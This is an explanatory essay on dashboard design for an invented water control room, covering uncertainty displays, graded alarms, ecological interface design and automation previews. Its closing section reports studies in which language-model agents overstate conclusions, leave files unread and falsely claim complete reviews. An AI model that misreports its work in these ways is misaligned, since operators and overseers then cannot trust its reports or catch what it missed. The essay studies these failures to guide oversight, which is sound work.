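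Each person used one of ten displays. By the end, people using dotplots with 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average. That was 5 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 8) higher than for people who saw only the most likely arrival time, and the dotplot group's decisions were also more consistent. Cumulative plots, which show the chance of still catching the bus at each moment, did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought them hard for the public to read. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had found only that people's probability estimates varied somewhat less with dotplots than with smooth curves.

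Describing the uncertainty in text gave mixed results. People who were told a time at which the bus had a 60% or 99% chance of still being on its way did nearly as well as those with the best graphics. With an 85% chance, they did little better than people with no uncertainty information. The middle value oddly did worst, so random variation may have played a part. Still, a designer who chooses one probability for everybody takes a risk that a dotplot avoids.

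The participants also had the advantage of seeing the result of every decision within seconds, which control-room operators lack. Performance with the best displays improved by about 5 points during the study, as much as the final difference between those displays and the one that didn't show uncertainty. An operator who deals with one possible shortage a month would need over three years to get the same practice, so training on past cases seems essential.

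### Words and graded alarms

Researchers disagree about whether numbers convey uncertainty better than words. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) cites several experiments in which people given numerical probabilities decided no better, and sometimes worse, than people given phrases such as "somewhat likely". In another experiment it describes, people had to identify icons as hostile or friendly. They did better when the screen showed uncertainty only by blurring the icons than when it also gave a probability.

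Fernandes and colleagues point out that different readers interpret the same phrase about probability differently, which is a problem when they have to agree on what it means. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a chance of 10% or less, but when David Budescu and colleagues tested its terms in 24 countries, readers tended to place them closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the definitions, so a control room should probably print the range too.

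A word can mislead even when readers understand it correctly. A 5.5% chance of a shortage is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, which sounds like a reason to do nothing, but the operator in the earlier example should start the standby pump. Numbers can mislead too, because people react too little to changes near 0% or 100%, as Cha and colleagues note. A rise in reliability from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts the number of failures by four fifths.

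Graded alarms would help with the control room's 509 daily alarms, of which only about 9.5 are true. Suppose the software labels 16 of them "likely" and the other 493 "possible", and 8 of the true alarms are in the first group. An operator can answer all the "likely" alarms and find a fault in half of them. The "possible" group contains about one fault for every 330 alarms, or three faults every two days. If nobody checks that group, those faults will be missed, just as if the software had deleted the alarms.

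In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested graded alarms on people doing a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for signs of a problem. The alarms helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load. This supports using the grades to decide which alarms to answer first, as long as the designer checks the grades with a calibration table.

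### Pilots and icing advice

The studies of aircraft and cars test a more demanding use of uncertainty, where the automation continually displays how far to trust it. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, studied pilots using an AI system that helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses, so following wrong advice is dangerous. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence as it changed during the flight.

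The pilots who were shown the system's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more closely. Because the pilots were experienced and making urgent decisions, the result is good evidence for control rooms, although operators may have less time to practise with such a display.

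*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports another icing experiment, in which 18 pilots had a decision aid and nine did not. The aided pilots did better than the others when the advice was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. The loss was especially large when the display gave instructions rather than describing the icing and leaving the response to the pilots. When the software's estimate is uncertain, designers should therefore prefer a description such as "ice probably on tail" to an instruction.

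### Drivers in snow and fog

Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated self-driving car in snow. One group saw seven bars showing how well the car could cope. These drivers spent more time looking away from the road than the others, but took control faster when necessary. They also trusted the car less, which the researchers interpreted as better judgement of its limits.

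In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), some drivers saw a symbol of an uncertain face when the car was in an unclear situation. If the automation then failed, those drivers had more time left before a collision than the control group did. Unlike Helldin's drivers, they also trusted the car more.

For his Loughborough University thesis, *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, Kunze (2019) had 34 people ride in a simulated car while doing a visual search task on a tablet. The car's sensors became less reliable as fog reduced visibility from about 1,000 to 90 metres. Half the participants saw a heartbeat on the instrument panel that rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the car's uncertainty increased. After about 20 minutes the automation failed, seven seconds before the car would hit a stopped vehicle.

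The heartbeat display raised or lowered people's trust in the car depending on the conditions. Those who had it trusted the car 77% on average at a visibility of about 1,000 metres and 43% at about 400 metres, while the other group's trust did not change with the fog. People with the display also watched the road more when the fog got thicker. After the failure, they came within 2.8 seconds of a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for the others.

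Kunze also stopped the simulation without warning to ask about the surrounding traffic. People with the display answered 46 of 68 questions correctly, and those without it answered 33 of 68. The difference is statistically significant, but the test treats each driver's four answers as independent, which makes the result look stronger than it is.

The whole instrument panel also flashed red for half a second whenever the heartbeat rose, so some of the benefit may have come from a signal to look up, which a simple alarm could provide. The heartbeat matched the fog perfectly, but a real car's estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong.

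### Software agents that explain their plans

US Army researchers have tested showing uncertainty as part of a wider explanation. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model divides what people need to know about an AI agent into its current plan, its reasons, and the likely results, including how uncertain those are. Cha and colleagues, who work on the model, review two series of experiments that had different results.

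In one series of experiments, people chose between two plans for using unmanned vehicles to protect a military base. The software recommended one plan, but in three eighths of the trials the other was better because of new information the software lacked. In the first experiment, uncertain items appeared as partly transparent icons, which had little effect on performance. In the second, the screen also gave the reason for the uncertainty in yellow text, such as a road's condition being unknown, and people did better with this information than without it.

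The first experiment added predictions and uncertainty together, and the researchers redesigned much of the screen before the second, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show which change mattered. But the second experiment compared versions of the new screen with and without uncertainty, so its results are good evidence that showing uncertainty helped. The written reason seems a likely cause of the improvement, because someone who knows that the road is the problem can look for a report about it.

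The other series concerned a small robot that travels with an infantry squad. People who could see its plan, reasons and predictions understood the situation better and trusted the robot more than people who saw less. When the screen also showed uncertainty, neither improvement was statistically detectable. Cha and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have helped people adjust their trust, but that would not explain why the improvement in understanding was also undetectable. The extra symbols more likely made a display designed for quick glances harder to read.

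### How people read a language model's confidence

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a percentage, and a calibration table can test both. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), Xiong and colleagues asked models for a percentage and found that most answers were between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. People use such numbers in much the same way, and the models may have learned the habit from them.

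Readers also misjudge how accurate a system's output is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence.

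The exact wording also matters. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

The models in these studies are several generations old, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but readers would still trust a long answer more than a short one. A company that uses such a model in a control room should therefore compare outcomes with the operators' estimates as well as the model's. If operators take "probably a worn bearing" to mean 80%, and the bearing is worn in 60 of 100 such cases, the screen should show 60%. A hedge is useful only if it appears in the summary that the operator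 reads.

### Whether uncertainty overloads people

Uncertainty displays can add work. In Kunze's experiment, people with the heartbeat display rated their effort at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for those without it, because they had to keep checking it. They also solved fewer search tasks. In a later experiment, Kunze replaced the heartbeat with a display that drivers could notice without looking straight at it. Drivers checked the new display less often and found it less tiring, and the benefits remained.

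Showing more detail about uncertainty can add to people's workload. In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues showed drivers the uncertainty of each of the car's functions separately. Less experienced drivers benefited most, but interviews suggested that the extra workload limited the benefit. In the Army experiments, however, added information had no clear effect on how much work people thought they were doing.

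Overload is therefore a good reason to show uncertainty selectively. In the control room, the software could calculate a range for all 200 stations but draw it only where it comes near a limit. The operator might then see four ranges instead of 200. If the calibration is poor, though, the software will leave out a range the operator needed, so the operator should be able to open the full set with one click.

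### Misreadings of the hurricane cone

People misread the hurricane forecast cone, a familiar display of uncertainty. The US National Hurricane Center draws the cone around the expected path of the storm's centre and sets its width so that the centre would have stayed inside about two thirds of the time in recent years. The cone widens because positions further ahead are harder to predict, and it does not show the size of the storm.

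Broad and colleagues (2007) studied how people in Florida understood the hurricane forecast cone during the 2004 season. Some thought places outside it were safe. Others focused on the line down the middle, which was dangerous when Hurricane Charley turned towards a stretch of coast south of Tampa that was inside the cone but away from the line. Later experiments found that people also take the widening cone to mean the storm will grow.

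Replacing the cone with a set of possible paths makes people less likely to think the storm is growing. But Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) found that people then expect more damage at a place that lies on one of the drawn paths, even though the software could just as well have drawn that path slightly to one side. People sometimes misread intervals too, taking the lower end of a range for the day's highest temperature as the night's lowest.

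These errors are serious, but people misread single figures too. Those who see only the most likely path or arrival time tend to treat it as more precise than it is, the same mistake made by those who looked only at the middle line. It is better to find out how people misread a particular display and change it. While piloting their bus app, Fernandes and colleagues noticed that people were using the "late" labels to judge when the bus would come. They removed the labels because they added nothing to the forecast.

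### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while vague statements that the figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. A designer can therefore show uncertainty with little loss of trust by giving numbers.

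Those participants read a figure once and never learned whether it was right, whereas operators use the same software every day and do find out. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) came closer to operators' situation in three experiments where people acted as managers of a road maintenance company. They used forecasts of the overnight temperature to decide whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty for ice. People who also saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only the temperature grew reluctant to act on them, and showing the probabilities reduced this effect. Advice on whether to salt did not help by itself, but combining it with probabilities gave the best results.

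If the road freezes, a forecast of 1°C looks wrong, but a forecast that includes a 30% chance of freezing does not. Bad forecasters could use the same reasoning to excuse their errors, saying they never claimed to be certain. A calibration table would expose them by comparing the probabilities they gave with how often the events happened.

Trust can also spread from one figure to another. Kunze describes an experiment by Keller and Rice in which 36 people watched two gauges while doing another task. An automatic aid for one gauge was always right, while the aid for the other was less reliable in some groups. In those groups, people did no better on the gauge with the perfect aid, apparently because they judged the two aids as one system. In a follow-up with 99 people, telling them how reliable each gauge was helped them rely on the right ones. A warning beside the doubtful figure is therefore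 better than one for the whole screen.

### Why authors leave uncertainty out

Charts rarely show uncertainty, even though doing so often helps. For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2020), Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers on the bus study, surveyed 90 people who make charts for others as part of their work and interviewed 13 prominent designers. They generally agreed that showing uncertainty was valuable but usually left it out. Some didn't know how to calculate it or didn't have the data. Others worried about confusing their readers or making their own work look less credible.

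Hullman argues that many authors see a chart as a way to convey a message, and leave out uncertainty because it gives readers a reason to doubt that message. This explains the omission better than a lack of technical skill does, because it applies even to authors who have the uncertainty figures. The designer of a control-room screen shouldn't have a message to convey, but a company might, for example if it pays a contractor by the share of stations shown in green.

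A company that stores its forecasts and outcomes can estimate most errors by subtracting one from the other. For a new sensor or model with no record, the dashboard can show "error not yet known" beside the figure, so that the operator doesn't assume the error is small because no range is shown.

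## Arranging overview and detail so that people notice the unexpected

Most dashboards make up for what they leave out with drill-down, which lets a person move from a summary to the records behind it. In the invented control room, clicking Station 88's green tile would open a graph of its rising motor current. But a green tile gives the operator no reason to click, so drill-down is a bad way to find problems that nobody suspects. It works well once somebody suspects a problem and wants to explain it.

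Operators could open stations without a specific reason. If they open ten at random in every eight-hour shift, they have about a 66% chance of opening Station 88 at least once in the week before its motor stops. Going through the stations in order is better, because ten per shift covers all 200 in just under seven days, though that is barely soon enough to reach Station 88 in time.

People also tend to start an investigation by looking around. Nolan (2023), in *Making your Automation a Better Team Player*, a talk for engineers who run large computer services, quotes a report by David Woods on how such engineers respond to outages. The engineers first looked across the whole system, then used what they saw to form theories. If a display shows detail only after people choose a station, they have to guess which station to choose.

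### A large system through a small window

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, call this problem the keyhole effect. A screen can show only a tiny part of the available data at once. If each of the 200 stations has its own page and four pages fit on the screen, the operator sees 2% of the stations at a time. The book compares this to living without peripheral vision. People normally notice movement at the edge of their sight and turn towards it, but a page that isn't open can change completely without anyone noticing.

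One of the book's examples is an AI system for diagnosing faults. It displayed readings as white numbers, which turned red while the system tested a component and purple once it had diagnosed an abnormal condition. The colour did not show what was abnormal or why it mattered. To find out, operators had to think of related readings, remember which menus led to them, open them one window at a time and keep the numbers in their heads. They also had to close old windows before these covered something new. This work increases when more things go wrong, which is when operators have the least time for it.

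People can also miss a sudden change when all the numbers are on one page. During the Apollo 13 mission, the controller responsible for the oxygen tanks had a screen with 54 changing numbers. The pressure in one tank rose from 996 to 1,008 pounds per square inch in a second, then fell to 19 within three more. Nobody noticed the change as it happened, and the team took 54 minutes to work out that there had been an explosion in the oxygen system. The controller later saw that the tank had lost its pressure, but by then many other readings were abnormal too. A graph would have kept the sudden drop in view, which might have helped the team separate the cause from its effects.

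Some designers let users arrange the windows themselves. When doctors in an operating room got a flexible monitoring system, they mostly kept the data in one fixed layout and left any rearranging for quiet periods. They apparently valued knowing where to look more than being able to call up any view.

In 1984, Woods had proposed a remedy he called visual momentum. *Visual Momentum Redux* (2012) defines it as how well an interface helps people move between the different kinds of information they need. In the control room, each station's page could keep a small map of all 200 stations in the corner and use the same layout and time scale as the other pages. The operator would then get oriented faster after each click, but would still need something to prompt them to open a station's page.

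### Showing exceptions or showing the process

An exception-only display, in its simplest form just an alarm list, shows only what a rule has flagged. It takes little attention on a normal day, but it can only show problems that somebody thought of when writing the rules.

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) divides events into three classes. Operators deal with familiar events through practice. For unfamiliar events that the designers anticipated, they can use alarms and written procedures. When an event is both unfamiliar and unanticipated, they have to improvise. In the 1960s, Jens Rasmussen's research group in Denmark reviewed 29 serious cases from the nuclear industry and 100 air transport accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose when people faced situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have.

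Rules are still useful. Good alarms and procedures prevent many accidents, and a collection of accidents leaves those successes out. But this finding suggests that adding more rules of the same kind will not remove the remaining danger.

The alternative is to keep the process visible, including how its measurements relate to one another, so that people can see abnormal behavior that no rule covers. This works only if somebody is looking, and Bainbridge pointed out that people can't watch an uneventful display effectively for long. A control room therefore needs alarms for urgent faults that designers can predict, and a view of the process for everything else.

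### How ecological interface design works

Vicente and Rasmussen's ecological interface design starts from constraints, the relationships that hold as long as a system works normally. For example, the water that enters a tank must either stay there or leave through the outlet. A fault breaks at least one constraint. Nobody can know in advance which one, so the display should show all the constraints that matter to the system's goals and every measurement needed to check them. Vicente and Rasmussen contrast this with the usual practice of giving each sensor its own indicator and leaving the operator to work out the relationships.

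The designer begins by describing the same system at five levels. For a pumping station with a tank, they might be:

| Level | Question it answers | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the system for? | Supply the town at 4 bar |
| Abstract function | Which quantities must balance? | Water in and out, energy in and out |
| General function | What processes does it use? | Pumping, storing, distributing |
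| Physical function | What state is the equipment in? | Motor current, valve positions |
| Physical form | Where is it and what does it look like? | Layout of the pump house |

Reading up the table shows why a part matters, and reading down shows how the system achieves a purpose. An operator who sees that the water doesn't balance can go down to the tank and its valves and ignore everything else. Ordinary screens mostly show the fourth level and a few figures from the first, so operators have to work out the balances in their heads.

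Next, the designer writes the balances as equations. Suppose a pump sends 300 cubic metres of water an hour into a tank, and 250 flow out to the town. The tank should gain 50 cubic metres an hour. If its base is 200 square metres, the level should rise by 25 centimetres an hour. The amount of missing water is

missing water = inflow − outflow − (base area × rate of rise)

If the level rises by only 10 centimetres an hour, the missing water is 300 − 250 − (200 × 0.1), or 30 cubic metres an hour. Even if the inflow, outflow and level are all within normal limits and the station has no leak alarm, the balance shows that water is escaping or an instrument is wrong. To find out which, the operator can close the inlet and the outlet. If the level then falls by 15 centimetres an hour, the tank is leaking. If it stays the same, a faulty flow meter is the more likely cause.

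An energy balance would reveal the worn pump at Station 88. The pump delivers the same flow at the same pressure as before, so it does the same useful work. But the motor draws 75 amps instead of 60, so at a steady voltage it uses roughly 25% more power. If the station was 75% efficient before, it is now 60% efficient. The display would show this drop even if its designer had never thought of worn pumps, and even though the current is still below the amber limit.

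The last step is to draw each balance so that people can see when it no longer holds. The designer could put a bar for inflow above the tank and a bar for outflow below it, on the same scale, with one arrow for the expected change in level and another for the measured change. When the balance holds, the arrows have the same length.

To support the use of pictures, Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment in which the psychologist Egon Brunswik had people judge an object's size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the arithmetic answers varied over ten times as much because some were wildly wrong. In a control room, a quick answer that is nearly right is often more useful, though the operator may need the exact numbers later to measure a leak.

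### Limits of the method

Measurement errors limit which leaks a balance can reveal. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1% for each of the two flow meters and 5 millimetres for each level reading. Over an hour, the calculated loss of water has a standard deviation of about 4 cubic metres an hour, so the leak of 30 is easy to see, but a leak of 4 is not. Over ten minutes, the standard deviation is about 9 because the level has had less time to change, so even the larger leak is only just over three standard deviations. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that such errors might make the displays less useful. They also note that designers can't draw constraints they don't know about, and that sensors can't measure everything a balance needs.

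An alarm for missing water would be sensible, because one rule would cover leaks, stuck level sensors and faulty meters. Much of the benefit of ecological design may come from working out the balances, however the designer then uses them. But an alarm needs a limit and hides anything below it, and the operator who answers it will want to see which flow changed and when, which the drawing shows.

### Simulated process plants

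Kim Vicente first tested the method on DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs. Theoretical experts and novices each used two displays. One showed only the component settings and the variables the plant was meant to control, and the other added functional information such as the balances. Participants watched the plant for 25 to 30 seconds at a time, then recalled the final readings and diagnosed the plant's condition. The plant worked normally on some trials, had a fault on others, and broke the laws of physics on the rest.

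People made better diagnoses with the fuller display, but mainly the experts benefited. Diagnostic accuracy was correlated with memory for the functional variables but not with memory for the physical ones. Participants had only one session to get used to each display and got no feedback, so the test resembled the unfamiliar events the method is meant for. However, they watched the plant without controlling it. The fuller display also contained more information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the added content from that of the way it was drawn.

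In a later study, *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people controlled a version of the plant for six months, using either an ecological display or a conventional piping diagram. They started it up, adjusted it, shut it down and handled routine and unusual faults. In a 1998 paper from the same research programme, Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente reported that the ecological display could improve performance and understanding, but only for people who thought about the feedback they got. Those who relied on surface features could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly, so even a good display can require training.

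### Nuclear operators in a simulator

The strongest test used professionals. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, brought six licensed crews to a full simulator of the kind of nuclear plant they operated. They compared three displays for the turbine side of the plant:

- a computer version of the plant's original wall panels;
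- an improved version with small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings;
- an ecological display.

Each crew handled six scenarios, only three of which had written procedures. Each scenario ran for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, and the crew then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with the problem. An expert awarded points for actions that specialists had chosen in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

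The turbine operators did better with the ecological display only before the first alarm in scenarios without a procedure. The combined effect of display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) and accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. The choice of display made little difference in scenarios with a procedure, or after the alarm in any scenario. The researchers had also expected a benefit after the alarm in scenarios without a procedure.

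All three displays came with the same alarms, which may explain this result. Once an alarm sounded, every operator knew roughly where to look, so drill-down and ordinary diagrams were good enough. Before then, only a view of the process could give them a reason to look. The ecological displays also improved the operators' measured situation awareness in events beyond those the plant was designed for, but not in events covered by procedures.

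The main result comes from only six operators, who each completed one run per display in scenarios without a procedure. They had about seven hours of training, compared with years of experience with the original layout. This makes the improvement before the alarm more impressive, and suggests that more practice might have produced a benefit after the alarm too. The scores don't measure how many minutes of warning the operators gained.

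Lau and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the nuclear industry had not widely adopted the method. Greg Jamieson had earlier tested it on licensed operators in a petrochemical simulator, and his results supported many of the laboratory findings. Anokhin (2017) reports that the displays considerably reduced operators' mental load, reaction times and errors in experiments at nuclear plants. These results are encouraging, but finding out whether the displays prevent accidents would take many plants and years.

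### Returning to control after automation

A view of the process may not be enough if operators have stopped taking part in it. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which is software that applies specialists' rules. When the system failed and people had to decide for themselves, those who had relied on automation took longer, and their slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The size of these effects depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

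People with full automation still noticed the facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working on a problem to passively receiving the answer. If so, better graphics alone won't restore understanding, because the operator can see the data without thinking about it.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber studied which parts of a task people should keep. Thirty people did a simulated control task at several levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the execution of decisions helped most while everything worked, but made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. When software chose between the options, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly.

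These results suggest that more automation doesn't always mean less awareness. Perhaps people who don't have to choose have more time to follow what is happening. For the control room, the results suggest letting software recommend pump settings while operators make some of the changes themselves. But both experiments used simulated tasks, so a company should try this with its own operators before relying on it.

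### What to show about the automation itself

Operators need to follow what the automation is doing as well as what the plant is doing. A good screen for Station 88 would show four things about its controller:

| Information | Example at Station 88 |
|---|---|
| Current mode | Automatic, holding 4.0 bar |
| Recent actions | Raised motor speed 14 times this week |
| Next intended action | Will raise speed again if pressure drops below 3.9 bar |
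| Closeness to limits | Motor current 15 amps below the safety switch |

The same command can have different effects depending on the mode. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, cites the crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. At an assumed approach speed of 145 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet a minute, so the plane would have descended almost four times as fast as they intended. A display that showed the expected path for either setting would have made the difference easier to see.

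Without a record of recent actions, people can look in the wrong place for the cause of a change. Woods and colleagues describe infusion pumps that gave heart surgery patients powerful drugs when the doctors thought the pumps were off. The small screen showed the target rate and messages, but little evidence of whether any drug was flowing. One fault could produce several different alarm messages. The doctors saw the patients' condition change but did not realise that the pumps were responsible. They treated the changes by other means, and no patient was harmed. A running total of the drug delivered in the last ten minutes would have shown that the pumps were delivering it.

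Software operations show why it is useful to tell operators what automation will do next. Many computers install updates automatically, often at about the same time and without showing operators anything. Nolan lists this among the risks of automation that works out of sight and mentions a serious failure in March 2023 at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. She recommends showing what the automation has done and what it is going to do, in order and with all settings, and giving operators a way to suspend or cancel it.

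Terraform, a program that changes a company's servers and network settings to match a written description, can list every planned change for an engineer to check before approving. But a list of actions can omit their consequences. Slack's engineers missed a critical warning when they tried to turn off a security feature for the records that direct internet traffic to the company, because they were managing those records through Terraform.

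The list should also compare what the actions need with what is available. In 2019 engineers at Grafana Labs added new programs to shared computers that didn't have enough room for them. The new programs had a higher priority than the existing ones, so the scheduling software removed a production program to make space. This set off a chain of failures that took down the rest of that service. A preview reading "Not enough room: will stop 1 production program" would have given the engineers a chance to cancel.

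Nolan's advice comes from incidents like these rather than experiments, so it doesn't show how often engineers would read such a preview. If 50 harmless plans appear every day, people may approve the next one without looking. It would help to put unusual changes, such as stopping a production program, at the top of the list.

### Choosing what stays permanently visible

A permanent place on the screen is best for information that people need before they know they need it. The designer of the control room could choose it as follows:

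1. Write down what the system is for and pick a measurement for each purpose, such as the pressure in the town or the hours of water left in the tanks.
2. List the balances that should hold. Check that sensors measure every term, and add a sensor or mark the balance as unknown where they don't.
3. For each balance or measurement, ask what would make an operator open its details. If an alarm would do so in time, the details can stay behind a click. If nothing would, the display needs to show that item permanently.
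4. Draw each permanent item as a change from its own normal level, with enough history to show a slow drift. Two graphs per station, one for missing water and one for efficiency, make 400 graphs. At 60 by 20 pixels each, they fill about a quarter of an ordinary 1920-by-1080 screen.
5. Keep every station in the same place, even when it is healthy. Sorting the worst to the top is useful in a separate list, but on the main view it would stop operators from learning where to look.
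6. Reserve space beside the process for the automation's mode, recent actions, next action and closeness to its limits. With 200 controllers, a row of 200 short bars can show how close each is to its limit, and a click can open the rest.
7. Play back recordings of past faults with the alarms removed and check whether anything on the permanent view visibly changes. If not, add the missing measurement or accept that the fault needs an alarm.

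If the screen runs out of space, the designer should remove whatever already has a reliable alarm before removing the balances. At Station 88, the motor current could move to a screen one click away, since an alarm covers high current. The efficiency graph would stay, because it shows the pump wearing out days before that alarm would sound.

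## Using summaries written by language models

Graphs and alarms help an operator at the screen, but the morning crew wants to know what happened overnight. The 200 stations send the invented control room 1,152,000 figures during an eight-hour night. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can summarize them in a paragraph within seconds.

A display that shows an average or a worst-of colour follows a fixed rule, so its designer can work out in advance what it will hide. A language model follows no such rule, and it may mention a lost radio link in Monday's report but omit the same fault on Tuesday because other events that night led to a different text. Checking Monday's report therefore reveals little about what Tuesday's will omit.

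Fluent prose also doesn't show when something has been left out. A dashboard can turn a station's tile grey when the station stops reporting, but a written report that omits the station reads as smoothly as a complete one.

Suppose the model writes this at 06:00:

> All 200 stations held pressure overnight. The main pump at Station 57 stopped at 02:14 and restarted a minute later. No action is needed.

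| Fault | In the report | In the station records |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualification | "All 200 stations held pressure" | 194 did, and the other six lost their radio links for part of the night |
| Omitted exception | Nothing about Station 88 | Its motor current has risen from 60 to 75 amps in a week |
| False claim of success | The pump "restarted a minute later" | The controller sent a restart command, but the main motor's current stayed at zero and the standby pump took over |

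Comparing each sentence of the summary with the records would reveal the false restart and the unsupported "all", but not the omission of Station 88, because the summary has no sentence about it to check.

### Dropped qualifications

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten language models with the original scientific texts. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantities, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

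One study found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary of the study described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients but omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. Asked simply to summarize the abstracts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 31 broad conclusions, ChatGPT-4o 65 and LLaMA 3.3 89. The Claude models' counts did not differ significantly from the originals'. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common in most models' summaries. DeepSeek's count rose from 46 to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

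This is a strict test, since few readers would be misled by "is associated" in place of "was associated". But when experts summarized 100 full medical articles for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*, their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion (summaries with one divided by summaries without) were 4.85 times as high for the three models in that comparison as for the experts. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a press office might have done worse.

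Language models may rate broad claims too highly. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that they rated such claims higher than both laypeople and scientists did. It also reports that ChatGPT-5 preferred broad claims for reporting science, while people disliked them.

Tests on 2026 models show the same fault, at very different rates. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) examined research reports with citations, written by seven systems. For each main conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially overstated. On one set of research questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude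 Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

The model's scores are rough. A person who independently rated 73 of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. But this disagreement probably can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 27% and 93%.

One cause was that the systems opened few of the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search extracts for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and instructions to calibrate their claims to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither change alone had nearly as large an effect. For the nightly report, this is a reason to give the model the stations' records rather than a digest of them, and to tell it to report gaps in the data.

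### Omitted exceptions

A model can also leave out an exception because it never read the file that contained it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 AI agents, language models that can use tools to carry out a task in steps. The agents had to review every file in a folder, for example to audit a billing service or check a set of mathematical proofs. Each model's working memory could hold all the files in a task at once. A program then checked each agent's recorded steps and counted a file as read if they contained even one line unique to it.

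In 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68%, the agent left at least one file unread. It disclosed this in its report in 152 of those runs, gave no indication of it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409. Even if the agent also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs where it had opened every file, fewer than half of those claims would have been true.

The agents misled their readers in different ways. Claude Opus 5 left files unread in 61 runs. It disclosed this in 25 reports and falsely claimed a full review in the other 36. Grok-4.6 left files unread in 82 runs. It didn't mention the gap in 54 reports and made a false claim in only eight. A program that checks claims against records could catch all 36 of Opus 5's misleading reports but only eight of Grok's 62. To catch the other 54, it would have to go through the list of files and check which ones the report left out.

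The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file, since an agent can't report a defect it hasn't seen. A reader who has only the report can't tell whether the agent opened every file.

### Claims of success that the record contradicts

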